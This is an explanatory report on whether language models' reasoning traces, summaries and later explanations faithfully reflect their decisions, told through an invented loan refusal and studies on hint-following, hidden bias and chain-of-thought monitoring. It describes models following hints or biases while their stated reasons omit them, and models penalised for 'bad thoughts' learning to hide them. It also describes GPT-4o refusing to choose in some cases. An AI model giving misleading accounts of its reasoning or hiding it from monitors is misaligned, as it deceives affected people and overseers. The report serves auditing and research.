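| Reasoning trace | "Debts are 45% of income and the policy warns above 40%. Two missed payments. Only 8 months in the job. The missed payments matter most here. Refuse. Open with the debts, since the policy has a number for them." |
| Reasoning summary | "I compared the application with the lending policy and found that debts and missed payments pointed to a refusal." |
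| Later explanation | "The applicant's debts take 45% of income, and savings are insufficient to cover an unexpected expense." |

The summary left out the short time in the job and the remark that the missed payments mattered most. The later explanation left out the missed payments and added savings, which the file doesn't mention. An officer who saw only one of these texts would probably find it reasonable.

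The trace is the fullest of the three, but it doesn't record the computation. The model might already have been bound to recommend refusal before it wrote the first line.

### From the computation to the trace

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes by which a prompt can lead to an answer:

```
prompt → trace → recommendation
prompt → recommendation
```

The decision depends on the written reasoning in the upper route and bypasses it in the lower one. Both routes can operate at once, and the trace looks the same whichever route produced the decision.

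*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on reading traces for signs of misbehaviour, gives two reasons why a trace might still be informative. Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps. On easier tasks, a model may still tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. A loan refusal looks like an easier task, because a capable model could go straight from the 45% debt figure and two missed payments to a recommendation. If so, the lender is relying on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning.

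Models can also do a growing range of tasks without a reasoning trace. The Stack reports that AISI, the UK government's testing institute, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning. The model also had more control over what appeared in the trace, and its raw reasoning was more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret.

Researchers disagree about how serious a problem an incomplete trace is. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that traces can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava) replies that critics often treat an omission as a falsehood. A model spreads its computation over many parallel operations, so any account in ordinary sentences has to leave some of them out.

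That seems a fair defence of traces as a research tool, but it doesn't help the lender much, because Regulation B forbids leaving out a principal reason as well as inventing one. If the trace is accurate about debts but omits the missed payments that changed the recommendation, a letter based on it is still wrong.

Training affects this link too. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for two models whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI says it put no direct pressure on their traces because its earlier research had found that a model penalised for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. As a result, the traces can contain hallucinated content. A provider could presumably train its traces to read like good refusal letters, but they would then be worse evidence of how the model reached its recommendation.

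### Who can read the trace

A lender that rents a model from one of the large American providers usually can't read its reasoning trace. *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide, says that no setting returns the raw reasoning. Customers can request a summary, but newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, return an empty field by default. The guide gives "preventing misuse" as the reason for summarising and speed as the benefit of the empty field.

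This is a change from 2025. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, an earlier version of the documentation, notes that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries. A forum discussion, *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, quotes the company as estimating that only about 5% of reasoning traces were long enough to trigger summarisation, with the rest returned in full.

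OpenAI doesn't expose raw reasoning from its hosted models either, and sends a summary only if the customer asks for one. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives only "for safety" as the reason for withholding the raw reasoning. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) gives fuller reasons in its advice to businesses that run OpenAI's downloadable models themselves. It says they can read the raw reasoning but shouldn't show it to end users, because it may contain harmful material or reveal confidential instructions.

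Commercial protection is another reason to restrict access to reasoning traces. OpenAI removes stored reasoning from a conversation when, for example, a customer switches to another model family, and describes this as a safeguard against distillation (training a rival model on another model's output). Hiding traces from users would also guard against distillation, but OpenAI doesn't give that as its reason for hiding them.

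| Provider | What the lender's software can receive | Stated reason for withholding the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A summary on request | Preventing misuse |
| OpenAI, hosted models | A summary on request | Safety |
| Google, Gemini 3 and 2.5 | A summary on request | None in its developer guide |
| DeepSeek | The full trace | Does not apply |

The applicant sees none of this unless the lender passes it on. The lender may also have trouble using it as evidence. Anthropic returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning with each response. The lender could store that copy with the case but would need Anthropic's help to read it in a dispute. The lender can't get around this by asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the draft, because several Claude models may refuse. It can still ask for reasons that refer to the file, but it should not label them as the model's reasoning.

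### From the trace to the summary

A summariser receives only text, so it can't correct a trace that misdescribes the model's computation. Anthropic writes its summaries with a different model from the one the customer called, and states in its documentation that they preserve the key ideas. OpenAI's summariser also blocks harmful content in the trace, so some omissions are deliberate. A filter might remove an offensive remark about the applicant's neighbourhood, even though she would want to read that remark most.

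The style of a summary can make it hard to tell that another model wrote it. In a sample from OpenAI's documentation, a model is asked for the capital of France. The summary, written in the first person, mentions adding a hint of the city's charm, and the answer that follows is one plain sentence. An officer could easily mistake such a summary for the reasoning itself.

A good reason to provide summaries is that people struggle with raw traces. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found them long, repetitive and badly structured, and several couldn't follow how premises led to conclusions. In *ReTrace* (2025), the median error on one estimation task was 14.6 percentage points when participants used the raw text and 0.3 when they used either of two visual displays of it. Unlike a summary, the displays kept the original steps available, so they might suit an auditor better.

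There is little direct evidence on how well summaries match reasoning traces, mainly because outsiders can't read the traces of the most widely used models. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that summaries of Claude's reasoning were about a fifth as long as the full text and sometimes misrepresented it.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares the reasoning trace with the visible answer in 12 open-weight models. Young gave the models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of these cases, the trace contained words related to the hint and the answer didn't. That share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. In 0.5% of cases, the answer contained such words and the trace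 didn't.

These figures probably overstate the gap somewhat. Young searched for keywords, and some of them, such as "source" and "pattern", are common words that are more likely to appear by accident in a trace of several thousand words than in a short answer. The lender should still take the result seriously, because the draft in the loan case is a visible answer. If a colleague had left a note in the file saying "looks like a refusal to me", the trace might mention the note while the draft discussed only debts and missed payments.

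*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) measured how often summarising financial documents changes a model's decision. Two models judged companies from their annual-report discussions and earnings calls. When a model reread the same original, its decision changed for 7.0% of the report discussions and 5.7% of the calls. When it read a summary instead, its decision changed more than twice as often with every summariser tested. The study used summaries of source documents rather than of reasoning traces, but an officer who decides from a reasoning summary faces a similar risk, as does a lender that has one model condense bank statements before another makes a recommendation.

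A lender that runs an open-weight model can measure the summary's accuracy itself. It could take 200 traces, mark the factors in each trace and in its summary, and count omissions and additions separately. Additions are worse, because a factor that appears only in the summary has no basis even in the trace.

A summary can match its reasoning trace perfectly and still be unfaithful, because the trace itself may omit the factor that decided the case. Suppose, for illustration, that traces mention the decisive factor in 80% of cases and summaries keep it in 90% of those. The summaries then mention it in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. A lender that compared only summaries with traces would measure the 90%. Even if it improved the summariser until nothing was lost, the summaries would mention the decisive factor in only 80% of cases.

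### Explanations requested afterwards

A later explanation can be written without using the reasoning trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) includes the prompt used to produce one. The model receives a question and a predicted answer and must "explain why this predicted answer is correct". It gets no record of how the answer was reached, and the prompt doesn't allow for the answer being wrong.

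Suppose an employee asks a language model to "explain why we refused this loan." The lender can test the explanation by giving the model the same file and asking why the lender approved the loan. If the second explanation is as convincing as the first, neither is evidence of how the lender made the decision.

Asking for reasons in the original conversation may help less than expected. OpenAI models older than GPT-5.6 drop the reasoning from earlier turns by default, so a model asked "why?" has its draft in context but not its earlier reasoning. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes similar behaviour when the model used no tools. GPT-5.6 models keep earlier reasoning by default and can draw on it, although they may not do so accurately.

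In Anthropic's addition experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, although it had used a different method. Checking whether the stated method gives the stated answer would not have revealed this, because carrying the 1 also gives 95. A loan explanation can pass the same check, because debts at 45% of income are a sound reason to refuse a loan even if the model based its decision on something else.

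The researchers could tell the difference only because they had tools for inspecting the model's internals, which a lender that rents a model can't access.

### Can models learn to describe themselves?

Models can sometimes give partly accurate reports of how they make decisions. Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices, including choices between loans, according to randomly generated weights for each attribute. The models learned from examples of choices and were never shown the weights. When the researchers asked how much each attribute counted, the reported weights correlated at about 0.5 with the real ones, where 1 would be perfect. Training on accurate self-reports raised this to about 0.75, and the improvement extended to decisions outside that training.

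Other researchers have tested for self-knowledge more directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li and colleagues used measurements of models' internals as training examples. A trained model generally explained its own computations better than a different model did, even when the other model was more capable. Models' explanations also had predictive value in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which suggests that self-reports contain real information.

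None of these results justifies sending an applicant an unchecked self-report. A correlation of 0.75 leaves more than 40% of the variation in the weights unexplained, and nobody can tell from a single letter whether its self-report is accurate.

Training also requires correct answers. To get them in the loan case, the lender would have to remove missed payments, change debts, rerun the model many times and record the effects. Once it had measured these effects for a particular applicant, it could put them in her letter instead of the self-report.

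### Choosing a form for the reasons

The lender can decide what a rented model is allowed to write and whether the model makes the recommendation at all, but it can't control what happens inside the model.

Free text is the most flexible form. If the applicant had enclosed a letter explaining that she missed both payments while in hospital, a free-text draft could discuss her explanation, which no standard phrase would fit. It is also the easiest form to read. However, it is the hardest to test, because two drafts may give the same reason in different words, and it leaves the most room for invented reasons such as "insufficient savings".

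A lender can restrict the model to a list of fixed phrases, like the reason codes on a US adverse action notice. The lender can then count how often each code appears, compare the counts with measured effects, and have a lawyer approve every phrase in advance. If savings play no part in the system, the lender can leave them off the list. But the model may choose the nearest phrase when none is right, which Regulation B forbids. The list therefore needs an option that sends the case to a person.

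A structured record ties each reason to evidence:

```
reason:    missed payments
value:     2
document:  credit report
passage:   payment history, last 24 months
```

Software can look up the passage and reject the entry if the value isn't there. That would block "insufficient savings" and show the applicant which record to dispute. The lender can also require the model to fill in these fields before it writes its recommendation, so that they can influence it. But the check only confirms that the value appears in the passage. The model could still fill in a correct entry for debts and base its recommendation on the applicant's 8 months in the job.

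The last option takes the decision away from the model. It extracts facts from the documents, and ordinary software applies a rule. Here is one that a lender might write:

```
facts:   debtPercent = 45, missedPayments = 2
rule:    refuse if debtPercent > 40 and missedPayments ≥ 2
result:  refuse
```

The explanation is now the rule itself, and anyone can work out that one missed payment would have led to a different result. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a research version of this idea, Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into a program that computes the answer, so the reasoning from program to answer is faithful by construction. Young notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions that nobody can translate into a program.

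Errors can still enter through the facts. The model might misread a bank statement, though a person can check that against the document. A subtler problem arises if the lender asks the model for a judgement as though it were a fact, such as whether the applicant's employment is stable. The model then makes part of the decision again, and no rule explains that part. The extracted facts should be things that two careful readers of the file would agree on.

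For an ordinary loan refusal, the explicit rule is the strongest option, and the lender already has one in its scorecard. It could use the language model to read documents and fill in the scorecard's inputs, then base both the decision and the reasons on the points. The hospital letter would go to the officer, who can weigh it and record her assessment in her own words. If the lender still wants a model's recommendation on such cases, it should use structured fields for the evidence and free text only for what the fields can't hold. Before signing, the officer could also ask the model for the strongest reasons to lend and to refuse, as in a two-sided prompt from the study of false trust. Neither list would explain the model's recommendation, but an officer who reads both is less likely to sign the draft only because it is well written.

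## Testing whether stated reasons leave out what mattered

Every statement in a refusal letter can be true even though the letter leaves out what decided the case. In the invented loan case, the language model's draft might cite the applicant's debts and missed payments, which are both in the file, although the model would have recommended approval if she had lived in another district. To find that omission, the lender would have to run the model again with a different postcode and check whether the recommendation changes, because reading the draft would not reveal it.

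### Changing one detail at a time

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a detail that might matter, such as the postcode.
2. Copy each file and alter only that detail.
3. Run the original and the copy through the same model version, with the same prompt and settings.
4. Record every file in which the recommendation flips.
5. Read the reasons in those files and count how often they give the detail as a reason.

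In another invented example, the lender does this with 200 loan files, changing each applicant's postcode from a richer district to a poorer one. The recommendation changes in 24 files, and the stated reasons include the postcode in 3 of those. The lender might report that the postcode changed 24 recommendations and that the stated reasons omitted it in 21 of them.

Both numbers would be too high, because randomness in the model's output would have flipped some recommendations anyway. To find out how many, the lender runs the 200 unchanged files a second time, and 10 recommendations flip.

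| | Flips in 200 files | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode changed | 24 | 12% |
| Nothing changed | 10 | 5% |
| Difference | 14 | 7 percentage points |

The postcode reversed an estimated 14 recommendations, though with a sample of only 200 files the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 25. If the postcode had no effect, a gap this large would occur only once or twice in a hundred such tests, treating the two sets of runs as independent. The postcode appeared in the stated reasons for at most 3 of those 14 recommendations, so it was probably missing from at least 11.

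If the unchanged files had also flipped 24 times, the test would have given no evidence that the postcode mattered, and its omission from the model's stated reasons would have been accurate. Without the second run, the lender couldn't have told these two situations apart.

The direction of the flips gives another check. Random flips should go towards approval about as often as towards refusal. If 19 of the 24 flips went from approval to refusal and 5 went the other way, chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than once in a hundred tests. This comparison, known as McNemar's test, would miss a postcode effect that helped as many applicants as it hurt.

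The lender can conclude that the postcode probably affects this model's recommendations and that the stated reasons usually don't reveal it. It can't tell which 14 of the 24 applicants the postcode affected. To find out about one applicant, it would have to run her file many times with each postcode and compare the refusal rates. It also can't assume that the postcode had no effect in the other 176 files, because even if changing the postcode raises the chance of refusal from 60% to 90%, the model will often refuse both times.

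The result also doesn't prove that the stated reasons were false, since the debts and missed payments may have counted too. It doesn't show whether the lender discriminated either, because the model might be using the postcode as a proxy for ethnicity or for house prices. The lender would need further tests to find out which.

### Hints in exam questions

Researchers first ran tests like this on language models' explanations with multiple-choice questions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues built a bias into the prompt. For example, they arranged the sample questions so that the right answer was always (A), or suggested an answer themselves. The models' accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their explanations argued for the biased answer without mentioning the bias. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the design as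 comparing similar cases that differ in one biasing feature. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the reasoning trace.)

Another of Turpin's experiments is closer to a hiring decision. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) explains that the experiment used ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups. Turpin's team added weak evidence about each person, such as what they were doing or saying. The models sometimes chose according to a stereotype and used the weak evidence to justify their choice.

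In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models that produce long reasoning traces. They asked each exam question with and without a hint. According to Young, when the hint led the model to switch to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is complete.

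Chen and colleagues also corrected for chance, using the model's switches to options that the hint did not point to. If a model often switches to those options, some of its switches to the hinted option are probably random too.

### What the 2026 studies found

Young's *Lie to Me* extended the test to 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six types of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size had little to do with it. The type of hint mattered a good deal:

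| Hint in the question | Share of switched answers whose trace acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got the answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

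Models mentioned hints that suggested cheating more often than hints that applied social pressure. For a lender, the lower rate for social pressure is the most worrying result, because a loan file is more likely to contain a colleague's opinion than leaked answers.

These percentages depend heavily on the method used to judge acknowledgement. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the answer depended on the hint. A looser method, which accepted any trace with certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three models, gave 82.6% overall. For the professor hint it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, presumably because a trace can mention the professor without stating that his opinion determined the answer. Young also ran each question only once without a hint and didn't subtract answers that switched by chance, so the true rates may be somewhat higher than those in the table.

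DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% for faithfulness in Young's study, nearly twice Chen's figure. Young's more explicit hints may explain part of the difference. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a Redwood Research replication on thirty models, identifies the choice of judge model as another likely cause. Claude 3 Opus, a judge from the period of the original study, gave R1 a score close to Chen's, while Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same transcripts as far more faithful.

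In Redwood's replication, every Claude model still followed the hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. This contradicts what Anthropic wrote in the documents published with several recent Claude models, that these tests no longer worked because the models had largely stopped using the hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them, but the researchers could see only summaries of their reasoning.

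All thirty models were less likely to mention correct hints than incorrect ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint. In lending, if a colleague's note recommends refusing a loan and refusal is defensible, the model may be especially likely to follow the note without mentioning it.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, found that the reasoning of 11 models mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of trials, far below Young's 69.7%. The rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 57.1% for a Qwen model with very few trials. But these figures include trials in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly. Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint that had no effect hasn't left out anything that mattered, so Mehta's figure is not comparable with Young's.

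Mehta's results by type of hint are more useful, because they also show how often models chose the hinted answer. When the hint was that a user "who is usually correct" favored an answer, models chose it 45.5% of the time and mentioned the hint 43.6% of the time. They chose an answer attributed to a supposed textbook almost as often (40.9%) but mentioned that hint far more often (71.8%).

Mehta also tried to get the models to disclose more. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference, but telling them to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100% in the main experiment and to between 85% and 90% in a follow-up. The same instruction also led models to report hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none. In another experiment, it made them follow wrong hints more often (53.2% instead of 29.5%) and cut their accuracy from 43.6%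 to 27.7%.

A lender therefore can't solve the problem by adding "state whether the postcode influenced you" to the prompt. It would get more disclosures, but many could be false. Asking afterwards can also produce false disclosures. When Mehta asked models whether they had noticed a hint, 99.4% of the answers were yes, and Mehta calls their earlier silence deliberate. But Mehta accepts that the question may have inflated the figure by suggesting that there was a hint.

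### Race, gender and religion in realistic files

Names, colleges and addresses in real loan files and résumés can signal an applicant's race or gender. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview job candidates, changing only these signals. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the differences in interview rates were close to zero. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

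In one of these settings, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rate was 10% to 11% higher for Black and female candidates. Its decision flipped for 63 résumés, and its reasoning didn't mention race or gender in any of those cases. Some may have flipped by chance, but chance would not explain a gap of that size in the overall rates.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions. Their method, which they tried on seven models, works as follows:

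1. A language model reads 30 of the files and suggests details that could affect the decision. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
2. It writes two versions of each file, one with the detail more prominent and one without it.
3. The tested model decides on both versions, and McNemar's test checks whether the flips lean in one direction. The more details the researchers try, the stronger the evidence they require for each, since one of a hundred irrelevant details could easily look important by luck.
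4. Another model reads the reasoning wherever the decision flipped. The method reports the detail as an unmentioned influence only if at most 30% of those responses cite it. Repeating a fact from the file doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing it as irrelevant does.

One of the three tasks was loan approval, with 2,500 synthetic applications. These are some of the influences that the models' reasoning mostly left out:

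| Detail | Models affected | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | Five of seven | 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher |
| Proficient English | Three of seven | 2.1 to 4.8 points higher |
| Formal tone | Two of seven | 3.3 to 4.4 points higher |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 points higher |

One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, citing a debt-to-income ratio that was too high, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A reviewer who saw only one of these decisions would have no cause to object. Across all the flipped decisions in this test, the model cited religion in 12.4% of its responses.

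These effects are smaller than the ones Karvonen and Marks found, but if a detail shifted a lender's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, a lender with 100,000 applications a year would decide about 3,700 of them differently. Arcuschin and colleagues also tested their method by secretly instructing a model to favour or disfavour certain details, and the method detected 85% of these planted biases. It can only find an influence that a person or a machine has proposed testing.

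Altering only one detail is also difficult. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the suggested details because the altered files also differed in some other way. In the postcode test, a new postcode might no longer match the applicant's rent or the branch she visited, and the model could react to the mismatch instead of the district.

Removing names doesn't solve the problem. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study set in Singapore, 18 models read anonymised résumés and inferred ethnicity from the languages listed and gender from hobbies. Here the bias was mostly in the opposite direction, favouring résumés that suggested Chinese or Caucasian men over those that suggested Malay or Indian women. Asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce the bias and made it worse in some models. A postcode could reveal ethnicity in the same way, so a lender that deletes ethnicity from its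 files still has to test the remaining data.

It is less clear why models leave these traits out. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that training on human feedback may penalise a model for admitting that it relied on a stereotype. The trait may also affect the decision through the reasons the model does give. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a small model judge the same résumés under different names. The name changed how often the model made certain kinds of remark, and some of those remarks, such as that the candidate was overqualified, made rejection more likely. Being overqualified would then be a real reason for the rejection, but the model might not have given it if the candidate had had another name.

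### Comparing all the details at once

Testing one detail can reveal an omission, but it doesn't show how well the whole explanation matches the decision. Matton and colleagues measured that overall match by comparing how much each detail affects the answer with how often it appears as a reason in the model's explanations.

Their opening example has two candidates for a nursing job. GPT-3.5 preferred the 26-year-old woman to the 54-year-old man in 74% of 100 trials, citing skills, traits and age. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of trials. It never mentioned gender in either version.

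The general method uses three quantities:

```
effect       = average over the altered versions of
               KL(answers to the altered version ‖ answers to the original)
mention rate = share of explanations that present the detail as a reason
faithfulness = correlation between effect and mention rate, across the details
```

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is high if the model talks most about the details that matter most. Here is an invented calculation for one loan file, which the model would refuse 90% of the time as it stands:

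| Detail changed | Chance of refusal after the change | Effect | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 50% | 0.51 | 90% |
| Postcode | 70% | 0.15 | 5% |
| Time in job | 85% | 0.01 | 60% |
| Debts | 88% | 0.002 | 95% |

The correlation is 0.18, so the stated reasons are a poor guide to what mattered. Debts appear most often in the stated reasons although they have almost no effect, while the postcode rarely appears although it has the second-largest effect. An auditor who forgot to test the postcode would get a correlation of 0.37, about twice as high, so the score's reliability depends on which details the auditor tests.

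Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to each version of a question and pooled data from similar details, because separate estimates would have been too noisy. On 30 of Turpin's social questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, the models scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The ranking of the models is uncertain because so few questions give wide ranges of uncertainty (0.42 to 1.00 for the highest score).

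What a model's explanations leave out can matter more than its score. GPT-3.5 scored best on the social questions, but its explanations left out the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's explanations more often left out something else. When asked whether a rich man or a low-income man was incompetent, GPT-4o declined to choose and said the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's incomes, the question was no clearer, but the model frequently chose one of them. Its safety training had probably taught it to be careful about social groups, and its explanation didn't mention that. An employer would worry more about GPT-3.5's omissions, despite its better score.

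### Does an omission make the explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava, who object to treating an omission as a falsehood, had small models repeatedly answer the same question containing a hint. With the professor hint, one model had a roughly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts, which suggests that a single trace often leaves out something the model could have included. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in data tags or a visual mark. The applicant receives only one letter, so if it leaves out her postcode, it doesn't help her that another draft might have mentioned it.

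The hiring and lending studies largely answer the objection that the hints are artificial, since names and religions do appear in real files. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found similar behaviour without any hint. When asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes answered yes both times and gave a coherent argument for each.

The more serious objection is that hints are too easy to use. A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything down, so a trace that omits the hint might be little evidence about harder work, for which the model needs the trace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It chose math problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten, then gave the model clues of varying difficulty. An easy clue stated the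 answer. A harder one might be an email containing a puzzle whose solution, plus 4, was the answer. If the model then got the problem right, it must have used the clue.

METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model couldn't have worked out the clue without writing out its reasoning. Only three had traces that plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for working it out. This standard is more generous than Chen's, because a trace passes if it shows the calculation, even if it attributes the calculation to a dream. When METR counted only explicit mentions, traces were unreliable even for hard clues.

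METR also had another model read the traces and judge whether the solver had used a clue. This model correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without one. It did almost as well with easy clues that the trace never mentioned.

*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) found a similar divide in 11 models. With simple hints, models chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than they would have chosen it with no hint. The excess was 3 percentage points for the most open models and 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required a calculation, it was at most 5 points.

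A routine loan or hiring decision resembles the easy case, because a model can react to a postcode or a name without writing anything down. Karvonen and Marks make the same point about résumés, for which a model can easily produce a plausible justification whatever drove its decision. METR's success with easy clues probably doesn't carry over to these decisions. A correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious if the trace contains no real solution, but almost every loan file contains respectable grounds for a refusal.

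Dhoot found that models usually wrote out how they had used a hint, even when it was easy enough to work out silently. But this tendency varies between models and could change with the next version, so a lender has to measure it in the model it uses.

Some loan files do involve harder work. If an applicant is self-employed and the model has to estimate her income from a year of irregular bank deposits, it will probably need to write out the sums, and an officer can check them in the trace. Once it has the income figure, though, the recommendation is easy again, and her postcode could still change it without appearing in the trace.

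## Testing whether the written reasoning determined the answer

Changing the loan file shows which details affected the recommendation. To find out whether the model's written reasoning also affected it, a tester keeps the file the same and changes the reasoning. If the model still recommends refusal however the reasoning is changed, the reasoning probably had no effect, and the lender has little basis for presenting it as the way the model reached its recommendation.

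### Four ways to alter the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set out four tests that later researchers have built on. On the invented loan trace, they would look like this:

- Truncation: cut the trace off after "Two missed payments" and make the model answer at once.
- Error insertion: change "Two missed payments" to "No missed payments", let the model continue writing from there, and then ask for its recommendation.
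- Paraphrase: have another model reword the opening sentences, and let the original model continue from the new wording.
- Filler: replace the whole trace with a row of dots.

If cutting the written reasoning short or inserting an error doesn't change the recommendation, that suggests the model didn't rely on the text. An unchanged recommendation after a paraphrase suggests that the model used the meaning of the sentences rather than information hidden in their exact wording. If replacing the sentences with dots works just as well, the model needed at most the extra computing time.

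Suppose the lender truncates a large number of traces at four points and compares each recommendation with the one that followed the full trace. These figures are invented:

| Reasoning kept | Same recommendation | Different recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 30% |
| 25% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 75% | 100% | 0% |

The mean disagreement is (30 + 20 + 10 + 0) ÷ 4 = 15%. Without the reasoning, the model gave a different recommendation 30% of the time, so the reasoning affected the answer in some runs. Removing the last quarter of the trace never changed the recommendation.

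The lender can't conclude that the reasoning was useless in the other 70%, because the model has only two options and would still match about half the time if it guessed at random without a trace. The mean also doesn't show which part of the reasoning mattered. Disagreement of 60%, 0%, 0% and 0% also averages 15%, but in that case only the first quarter of the trace affects the answer. None of these figures shows whether the sentences that mattered gave the real reasons.

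Lanham and colleagues ran the tests on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Their version of the mean disagreement was 44% for algebra and 2% for the easiest science set, and the test with inserted errors ranked the question sets similarly. Dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing barely reduced it.

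Written reasoning that changes a model's answers doesn't necessarily improve them. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other set except algebra. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did, perhaps because the largest model could often answer without reasoning in writing. These models are old now, but Lanham and colleagues acknowledged a limitation that still applies. They had no independent way to see the model's real reasoning.

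Inserted errors are the hardest of the four to interpret. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* describes models that make a mistake in their written reasoning and then silently correct it. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 but later uses the correct value, 13, in a sum without mentioning the change. When the tester alters the trace, the loan file still lists two missed payments, so a model that still recommends refusal may have ignored the trace or gone back to the file. The tester can only hope to tell which by reading what the model wrote after the error.

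### Removing one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used a cheaper method that needs only ordinary paid access to a model, at 1 to 2 dollars per model and task. They removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and counted how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also gave the model each sentence alone and counted how often it still reached the original answer, which they call sufficiency. Their overall score is:

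```
score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)
```

When MiniMax-M2.5 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, its reasoning had a necessity of 37% and a sufficiency of 61%, so it scored about 0.15. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% on the same task. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its answers to medical questions less than 2% of the time when a sentence was removed from its reasoning. Across 16 models, Basu and Chakraborty distinguish reasoning whose individual steps matter from "scaffolding", where writing out the reasoning helps but no particular sentence does, and "decoration", where neither the reasoning as a whole nor any particular sentence helps. Kimi-K2.5 was their clearest case of scaffolding. Reasoning raised its accuracy on maths problems by 94 percentage points, but removing a sentence changed only about 1% of its answers.

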